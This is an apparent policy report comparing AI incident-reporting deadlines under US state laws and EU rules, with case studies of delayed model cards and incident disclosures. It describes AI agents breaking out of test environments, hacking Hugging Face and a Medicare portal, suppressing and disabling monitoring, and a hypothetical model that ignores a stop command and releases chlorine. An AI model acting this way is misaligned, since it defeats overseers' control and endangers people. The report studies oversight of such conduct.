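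Because these deadlines start only when a company discovers, determines or becomes aware of an incident, they give it a reason not to look. If nobody reads Northmoor's logs, it won't discover the incidents recorded in them. The Code addresses this by asking signatories to have methods for finding incidents. The three states address it less directly, by requiring large frontier developers to describe in their published frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers can face a penalty if they don't do what they described.

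The 24-hour notice has a more serious weakness. A developer must give it on learning that "a critical safety incident" could kill or badly injure someone at any moment. Read literally, this means the event must already be a critical safety incident. If Curlew escaped and took over a hospital's ventilators, but hadn't yet hurt a patient or deceived Northmoor, the duty to warn the police within 24 hours might not have started. Any sensible company would call them anyway, and a court might interpret the words generously. But if legislators wanted a warning before the first injury, they should have required notice of any such danger, whether or not it already counted as a critical safety incident.

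### One accident under every law

California's incident-reporting duty has applied since the start of 2026. New York's and Illinois' both begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois' Act takes effect that day too, but its framework and audit duties don't start until 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

The following example of an accident in June 2028 would fall under all of the laws. Suppose a French supplier has built a safety control system on Curlew for water plants. On Monday 12 June, the system ignores an operator's command to stop, changes the passwords and releases chlorine gas at a plant in Lyon. The gas puts two workers in hospital. The plant tells the supplier that day.

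The supplier at first suspects its own software. On Thursday 15 June at 10 a.m., Northmoor's engineers read the logs and see that Curlew changed the passwords. The same system runs a plant in Illinois. Northmoor's safety committee doesn't meet until Wednesday 21 June, when it formally determines at 10 a.m. that a critical safety incident has occurred.

| Deadline | Who must report, and under which rule |
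|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 June | The supplier, under Article 73, if the disruption at Lyon is serious and irreversible |
| Friday 16 June, 10 a.m. | Northmoor, under the 24-hour rule in all three states, if workers in Illinois are in imminent danger |
| Saturday 17 June | Northmoor, under the Code, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| Sunday 18 June, 10 a.m. | Northmoor, to Illinois, and to New York if reasonable belief starts the time |
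| Tuesday 20 June | Northmoor, under the Code, if the changed passwords are a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Saturday 24 June, 10 a.m. | Northmoor, to New York, if the committee's determination starts the time |
| Tuesday 27 June | The supplier, under Article 73, if the only serious harm is to the workers' health |
| Friday 30 June | Northmoor, to California, and under the Code if the only serious harm is to health |
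| Thursday 6 July | Northmoor, to California, if "discovery" means the committee's decision |

The state laws cover any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models and don't limit reporting to incidents inside the state. For example, a developer can be required to report a gas leak in Lyon to California if the leak involves one of its frontier models.

The dates for Northmoor's first full report range from 17 June to 6 July, mostly because of differences in wording and type of harm. Deciding whether the Lyon disruption is irreversible could take longer than the two days allowed for reporting it. If staff can restart the plant that evening, the disruption is probably reversible. A cautious lawyer would send everybody a short report by Saturday and correct it later.

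If the wind had carried the gas away and the workers had gone home unharmed, Northmoor would probably not have to report anything to the three states. The European deadlines for infrastructure and cybersecurity could still apply.

### First reports and updates

The first report in the American states can be very short. It needs the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use. The laws don't expressly require the number of people hurt, the cause or the steps the developer has taken to prevent a recurrence.

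Because the reports are so short, a 72-hour deadline is practical, but developers don't have to add details later. All three states say that a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more. If Northmoor reported two injured workers on 18 June and one of them died on 25 June, none of the three states would require it to update the report.

The Code of Practice handles this better. Signatories must track the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved, their own response and, eventually, the root cause. The first report can leave out what the company doesn't yet know. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If Northmoor filed its first report on 20 June, its first intermediate report would be due by 18 July. If it then resolved the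 incident by fixing Curlew on 1 August, the final report would be due by 30 September.

Article 73 likewise lets the supplier send an incomplete report first and complete it later. In the meantime the supplier must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Since the supplier will want to repair the system, this gives it a reason to report quickly.

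### Who may read the reports?

People can't get incident reports from any of the three states through public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that California would share the contents with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, but the statute allows officials to do this without requiring it. They may also send reports to the federal government and other state agencies.

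In New York, reports go to DIGIT, which may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Illinois requires the developer to send its report directly to both the Attorney General and the emergency management agency.

The public gets an annual summary with anonymised, combined figures. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services' first summary is due on 1 January 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029, so an Illinois resident could wait two years for official news of an incident in January 2027. The summaries may be hard to anonymise. If a state receives only one report in a year, about a model that released chlorine, most readers will know whose model it was, so officials may publish almost nothing.

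The state systems also take reports from members of the public. A worker at the Illinois water plant could report Curlew even if Northmoor did not. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.

### Penalties

The state penalties for missing transparency reports also apply to unreported incidents. In each state, the fine depends on how serious the violation is. California allows up to $1 million per violation, while the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

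Earlier versions of both laws set higher maximum fines. The Assembly committee reported that California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster says New York's were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. A $1 million fine is 0.125% of Northmoor's $800 million revenue. News of a chlorine accident could cost the company far more in lost customers, so the fine alone gives it little reason to report one.

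Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but these penalties don't apply to them, so a start-up that lost control of a powerful model wouldn't face this fine for failing to report it.

The AI Act's much larger fines for model providers also apply to failures to report incidents, but a company can't be fined under the Act just for missing a deadline in the voluntary Code. The Commission would have to show that the company failed to report "without undue delay", though the Code's deadlines would presumably be good evidence of what that means. Member states set the penalties for breaches of Article 73.

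### Can one report satisfy everyone?

A developer must currently send separate reports. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (Public.Law, 2026) makes New York's duties additional to those under any other law, and California and Illinois have similar provisions. If a state official forwards Northmoor's report to another state, that doesn't fulfill Northmoor's duty to report there.

Still, a company could use the same report in all three states because they define the event in the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, while the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, treats New York's 72 hours as a marked departure from California. Both are right, because the company could write one report but would have to finish it by the shortest deadline. California's extra 12 days are therefore of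 little use to a company that also operates in New York or Illinois.

A federal standard could reduce the duplication, since each state can accept one that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York would still require a copy of the federal report when the developer filed it. Illinois would accept only a standard that also required independent audits, but would then treat a developer that met it as complying with the whole state Act. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't clearly contain a standard for reporting incidents.

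The EU has already removed some overlap between reporting rules. Makers of medical devices that contain AI report accidents under medical device law, and must file a second report under Article 73 of the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights.

In *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists 29 items that a report could contain and treats seven of them as mandatory. If every authority accepted this format, Northmoor could describe the Lyon accident once, but it would still have to work out which authorities to notify and by when.

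### Near misses and voluntary reports

Several researchers want governments to collect reports of events that fell short of disaster. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They treat the level of harm as one of seven design choices, along with others such as who reports, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. A system for punishing negligence and a system for learning from mistakes may need different choices, so copying all of one industry's rules is risky.

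*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, proposed requiring companies to report the worst incidents, letting them report others voluntarily, and giving the public a separate reporting channel. The state laws adopt a limited version of this. They accept reports from the public, and California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, but the laws offer nothing in return for a voluntary report.

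In American aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report unsafe events. NASA doesn't regulate pilots, and its staff remove identifying details before sharing what they learn. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally can't use the reports to punish them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can often avoid a fine or suspension. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

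A similar system for AI could collect the events that the state laws leave out, such as the theft of weights that nobody has yet misused. An engineer at Northmoor could describe how Curlew got around a network restriction, and engineers elsewhere could check their own models for the same behaviour. Anonymity would be much harder than in aviation, though, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, while perhaps ten companies train frontier models. A technical description alone might identify the company, so the body running the system might have to publish what was learned without describing the incident.

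### Objections to fast and broad reporting

Fisher Phillips describes the 72-hour deadline as one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations. The deadline could lead to over-reporting. Three days after an accident, engineers may not know whether the model, the customer's software or a human caused it. A company that fears a fine will report anything doubtful, and officials could spend so much time on harmless faults that they are slow to find a dangerous one.

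This complaint was reasonable about New York's first definition. AI agents do many things that no user requested, and cautious companies might have reported many of them, although the law also required evidence of increased risk. The complaint is much weaker against the current definition, which will exclude most faults. Officials are more likely to receive too few reports than too many. Companies also have some protection if an early report turns out to be wrong, because California and Illinois don't penalise statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith.

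Self-incrimination is the harder problem, because an incident report may show that the developer broke its own safety framework, which is a separate violation with its own fine. In Illinois, the developer must send the report directly to the official who can sue over that violation. The confidentiality rules keep the report from journalists, but none of the three laws clearly stops an injured worker's lawyer from demanding it in a lawsuit.

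The constitutional version of the objection is weak. Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination in American law, and in *California v. Byers* (1971) the Supreme Court upheld a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and give their names. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm, so filing a report need not be an admission of fault.

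The practical version is stronger, because a company that expects its report to be used in court will have lawyers write it, and they will leave out the speculation about causes that other engineers would find most useful. A legislature could bar courts from using a timely report as evidence but still let them use the underlying logs and witnesses. The injured workers in Lyon could still prove their case, and Northmoor's engineers could be franker about what went wrong. Protecting the company from all liability in return for a report would go too far, since it could then avoid paying for almost any accident by reporting it promptly.

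## How promptly have AI developers reported so far?

AI developers published safety documents weeks late, or not at all, for several important models in 2025. Since then, they have published these documents on release day for some of the best-known models. Developers have been slower to report incidents. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government that one of its models had got into a website run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach for most of that time, so a reporting deadline could have shortened only about the last month.

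### Model cards and release dates

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, to developers and paying subscribers on 25 March 2025. It published a short model card 22 days later, on 16 April. A Google product leader had told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow once the model was generally available. Google made the model generally available on 17 June, so the card came two months earlier than the product leader had indicated.

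In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to be open about its safety work. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The promise had no deadline, so timing alone couldn't show whether Google had broken it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether California's SB 53 would have required a transparency report had it been law at the time.

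xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in the meantime. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

| Model | First access for customers or partners | Card published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
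| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 1 November 2025, announced on 17 November | 17 November 2025 | 16 days, or none from the announcement |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None |

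The gap between release and reporting for Grok 4.1 can be measured from two dates, because xAI quietly sent some users' requests to early versions of the model for two weeks before announcing it. Under California's definition of deployment, the time limit would probably have started when those users' requests were first sent to the model.

The table covers prominent cases, and late cards attract more attention than punctual ones, so it can't show the industry's average delay. The two 2026 cards were on time, but SB 53, in force since January, may not be the reason. European duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the criticism of Google and xAI may have made other companies more careful. Anthropic had also been publishing cards on launch day for years.

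A prominent accusation under SB 53 involves a model whose card was published on time. Within a week of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own safety framework. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model working against its developer, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No penalty appears to have followed. Because the card was on time, outsiders could compare it with the framework within days of the release, which wasn't possible with Grok 4.

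### Four dates for each incident

A record of an incident needs more dates than a record of a release. It should include when the incident happened, when the developer learned of it, when the developer told those affected or a government, and when the public found out.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Notice to those affected or to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three outside organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
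| Google | May | By September | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June in California, 19 June in Australia | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September, within minutes | Unclear | By 25 September |

Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dated the earliest of these tests to April, so the public learned of it at least 91 days later. Google confirmed the May events in September, at least three months after they happened.

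Hugging Face recovered a record of the July attack that runs from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced this the next day.

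OpenAI's report on the September case was the quickest. An agent in a training run got out of its test environment and used another company's chatbot. According to California's later complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. The company had published its report by 25 September.

OpenAI disclosed other events that month, but their dates are less clear. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Czech newspaper article *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje* (Lidovky.cz) added that agents had posted 53 users' images on image-sharing sites. The agents posted the images before OpenAI tightened its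 research security in August, so the public learned of it at least several weeks later.

### The Medicare portal

The record of the Medicare case is unusually exact because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the timeline from these messages.

An internal OpenAI model, which the company had asked to research medical spending, got into Services Australia's statistics portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed the agency at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September.

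Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this was far too slow, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counted 84 days from first access to the email. That figure seems to combine a Californian start date with an Australian end date. Using either time zone for both dates gives 83 days. One day matters little here, but it would be a third of a 72-hour reporting window, so a statute that counts in days should specify a time zone.

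In its public statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said only that it identified the activity in "mid-August". The table tests OpenAI's reporting against several hypothetical deadlines, assuming the company first knew of the activity on 12 August, the latest date consistent with the documents.

| Hypothetical deadline | Notice due | Actual notice on 10 September |
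|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the developer knows | 13 August | 28 days late |
| 72 hours after the developer knows | 15 August | 26 days late |
| 5 days after the developer knows | 17 August | 24 days late |
| 15 days after the developer knows | 27 August | 14 days late |
| 30 days after the developer knows | 11 September | 1 day early |
| 15 days after the event | 4 July | 68 days late |

The documents show that OpenAI learned of the breach before 26 August, so it would have missed a 15-day deadline. It would narrowly have met a 30-day deadline, unless it knew before 11 August. A developer that had written up an incident would struggle to argue that it didn't yet have a reasonable belief that the incident had occurred.

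OpenAI could not have met the deadline in the table's last row, because it passed more than a month before the company's security team had documented anything.

None of these deadlines legally applied. The breach wasn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, since nobody died or was injured and there is no sign that it met the law's tests for catastrophic harm or deception. Similar duties in New York and Illinois hadn't taken effect. European rules on model providers cover models placed on the EU market, and OpenAI said this one was experimental and not intended for public release.

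Australia had no reporting law specifically for AI developers, and its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The country's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but OpenAI said it had found no access to patients' records. The agency, rather than OpenAI, would have had to report such a breach.

### What happened to the notice

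OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw it during a daily check on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

The minister responsible for the agency, Katy Gallagher, admitted that the inbox needed better handling and said it attracted hoaxes. If OpenAI had met a 72-hour deadline in August by writing to the same address, the message could still have waited a day and a half. A named recipient with someone on duty would have helped more than a deadline a few hours shorter.

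The first notice was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about credentials, meaning secrets such as passwords and access keys. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, and officials repeated this in a briefing for Gallagher on 18 September. But OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, listed credentials among the things its model had retrieved, according to the text IT-Online reproduced. A rule requiring only one report would have left the government with the earlier version, which is a strong argument for making updates compulsory.

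OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay in telling the public. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". An official may want time to secure a system before strangers learn that it was vulnerable, so the deadlines for telling the system's owner and telling the public should be different.

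### Slow detection, slow attribution and slow notification

Of the 83 days in the Medicare case, 54 passed before the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach, and 29 passed between then and the email. A 72-hour deadline would have moved the notice to 15 August and cut the total to 57 days. A 15-day deadline would have cut it to 69. Either deadline would have been worthwhile, but most of the delay would have remained.

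OpenAI detected the breach only because it began reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack, and might otherwise have taken much longer. The company told Australian officials that the review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which helps explain the delay but doesn't fully excuse it. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

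The delay in reporting the Hugging Face attack had a different cause. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Until then, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection, so a 72-hour deadline starting then would not have sped up its disclosure.

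A shared reporting system might shorten this kind of delay. If Hugging Face had sent its findings to an authority on 16 July, officials could have asked every large developer to compare them with its own logs. For this to work, victims as well as developers would need a duty to report, or at least an easy way to do so.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It used "serious" to mean conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. This amendment would cover events like the Medicare breach better than the current law does, but it would still need a reporting deadline, because without one a company could delay reporting what it finds.

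### OpenAI's own disclosure timetable

On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published reports on six incidents and a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. According to an Australian official's email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI would take up to six business days to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure, and up to 12 to publish those needing a minor investigation.

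OpenAI puts incidents that affect another organisation on its "Slow Track", for which it promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". Tom's Hardware suggested that this explains why the first six reports left out the Medicare breach. The slower track has a fair security rationale, because publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it can invite more attacks. But the framework is about publication, and the harm in Australia came from leaving the agency uninformed for a month. A private warning wouldn't have exposed the weakness to anyone else.

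OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism. It apologised to Australians and conceded that it should have handled its response better. Albanese said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had acknowledged that OpenAI's procedures weren't good enough. In late September, Altman wrote that the company had been slower than he would have liked to review and disclose incidents. OpenAI expected the rest of the review to take months. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

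### California's response

OpenAI and outside investigators voluntarily published the details of the Hugging Face attack, the year's best-known AI incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's incident-reporting law, according to Mission Local.

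Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report certain near misses to the Attorney General, including a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified. OpenAI's report would then have been due by 23 July, two days after the company disclosed the attack publicly, so the bill would have guaranteed the state a report, but not necessarily an earlier one.

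California turned to other powers when Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

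On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for missing an SB 53 deadline. Among other remedies, the state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation, though the state could count violations in other ways. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would matter far more than these penalties.

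The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry. It says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has cooperated, notified affected organisations and published detailed reports. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

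Bonta's complaint mentions an incident that OpenAI may have had to report under SB 53. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles the only kind of near miss that California's law covers, a model deceiving its developer. If the incident met that definition, OpenAI had to report it, but the public can't check whether the company did because these filings are confidential.

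Developers send incident reports through California's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state hasn't yet published its first annual summary, so outsiders don't know how many reports, if any, it has received. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that the state will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for future laws, but in its first year most of the evidence the public has seen has come from subpoenas and voluntary disclosures.

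### Incidents missing from the record

According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents, at most a third, public by the time of the lawsuit. Most of the incidents may have been trivial, and the count doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded. But outsiders can't work out OpenAI's typical reporting delay from the published cases, because the unpublished ones could be the slowest to be reported, the least serious or the hardest to investigate.

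Comparing companies is even less reliable. OpenAI has three of the five rows in the incident table, partly because it searched its old logs and published some of what it found. A developer that never searched would have fewer incidents to disclose, so ranking developers by disclosed incidents would penalise those that searched most thoroughly.

Most of the dates also come from the companies. Hugging Face could date the July attack from its own systems, but only OpenAI could say when it realised that its agents were responsible. In the Medicare case, the public would still know the date only as "mid-August" if a senator hadn't asked for the government's emails.

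## Do companies in other industries meet reporting deadlines?

Organisations in other industries often miss legal reporting deadlines. Sponsors of American clinical trials posted results on time for about 41% of the trials whose results were due by September 2019. Makers of medical devices did better, but could show they met the deadline for only about 70% of the accident reports they filed.

To calculate a compliance rate, a researcher needs a list of the filings that were due, and few regulators have one. Clinical trials provide the best evidence because sponsors register a trial near its start, so anyone can later check whether its results were reported.

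### Clinical trials

US law sets two deadlines for most drug and device trials after the earliest phase. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of the "primary completion date", the day researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome.

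*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers every trial in the public registry identifiable as due to report results, except those with official permission to delay or an unclear status. Of these 4,209 trials, sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%) and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the one-year limit.

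The deadline seemed to influence sponsors, since submissions rose steeply as it approached, especially from companies. But once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report it. Perhaps most companies that intended to comply had already done so.

Punctuality had not improved by 2022, when 37.5% of trials reported on time. The share of trials with no reported results may have fallen, though. In an internal analysis, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered and past their deadline, compared with 36% in the 2019 data. But King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the agency didn't disclose the period it examined, so the two figures may not be comparable.

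The European Union also gave sponsors 12 months to report results. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,274 trials with results due. Sponsors had posted results, on time or late, for 49.5% of them.

### Unused fines

The FDA could have fined late sponsors up to $10,000 a day, or $12,103 by 2019 after adjustment for inflation. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by then. They found no fines and no public record of any other enforcement under the 2017 rule that implemented the law.

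The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. By July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices and no fines. The agency also sends preliminary warnings, and FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 of these between 2013 and April 2026. The gap between the two counts suggests that most recipients of warnings fixed the problem, though the FDA may have chosen not to pursue some of them.

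Enforcement has become somewhat more active. In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. But when campaigners petitioned the FDA for fines, it refused, agreeing only to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

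The fine is easier to ignore because daily penalties can begin only if the sponsor fails to correct the problem within 30 days of a formal notice. Without a notice, the amount owed does not grow, however late the sponsor is. New York's daily fine for unregistered AI developers could have the same weakness, because officials must first give notice and hold a hearing.

Researchers at Oxford tried public pressure instead. Their software, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, reads the registry every weekday, calculates which results are due and names the sponsors that haven't filed them. One of the researchers told Clinical Trials Arena that the group's tracking had led the British Parliament to write to sponsors, which raised awareness of the rules. But the American tracker wasn't updated between February 2024 and March 2025. In *The FDAAA TrialsTracker is Back Online!* (2025), the Bennett Institute blamed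 ageing software, changes to the registry's website and a lack of money for maintenance. A government that wanted to detect missing AI filings this way would need to pay for maintenance.

There is limited evidence that naming late sponsors works. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, used the tracker's data to contact sponsors with many missing results. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) found that compliance among 39 sponsors rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months, though some sponsors got worse. The published summary mentions no comparison group, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

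Medical journals had a much larger effect on registration. In 2004 the editors of leading journals announced that they would not publish unregistered trials. Trials starting after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before enrolling patients, and older ones had to be registered by 13 September. Deborah Zarin and two colleagues at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%.

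Much like copyright law, the editors' rule worked by withholding something valuable from people who didn't register. It also made the legal deadline of 21 days after the first patient enrols less important for many researchers, because anyone who wants to publish in one of these journals has to register earlier.

### Medical devices

A medical device manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The 30 days start when any employee becomes aware of the event. If the event requires urgent action to prevent a serious risk to the public, the company has five working days from when a manager or supervisor becomes aware that such action is necessary.

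*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Of these, 13,587 involved deaths and 1.55 million involved injuries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of the reports late. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025), they filed 9.1% of all reports after more than 180 days, which is most of the late ones.

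Roughly another 15% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time. Together, the two groups came to more than a million reports (Schneider 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). An online form could prevent some of this by rejecting reports without valid dates, but it couldn't check whether the manufacturer had given the true date on which it learned of the event.

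According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025), three manufacturers filed about half of the late reports. Regulators could therefore substantially reduce late reporting by dealing with those three companies. But the law makes this difficult, because the FDA can seek a civil fine for a reporting failure only if the failure was a significant or knowing departure from the rules or created a risk to public health.

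The study couldn't count accidents that manufacturers never reported, so the true compliance rate may be lower than 70%. An editorial published with the study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), argued that regulators also need to look for problems in data from routine medical care. For AI incidents, this would mean checking records held by victims, cloud companies or developers instead of relying only on what developers choose to report.

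### Automated driving

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a crash-reporting order to 108 companies that made or operated vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA says that before the order, it had few sources of prompt crash notices and manufacturers reported crashes inconsistently.

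Companies had to report a serious crash within one calendar day and send an update ten days after first receiving notice of it. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains that "notice" had an unusually strict definition, which covered any information, even if incomplete, from any source and in any form. A company that learned from a newspaper that one of its cars had crashed could not wait for its engineers to confirm the crash before reporting it.

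The best-known violation involved Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. In October 2023 another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA both omitted the dragging.

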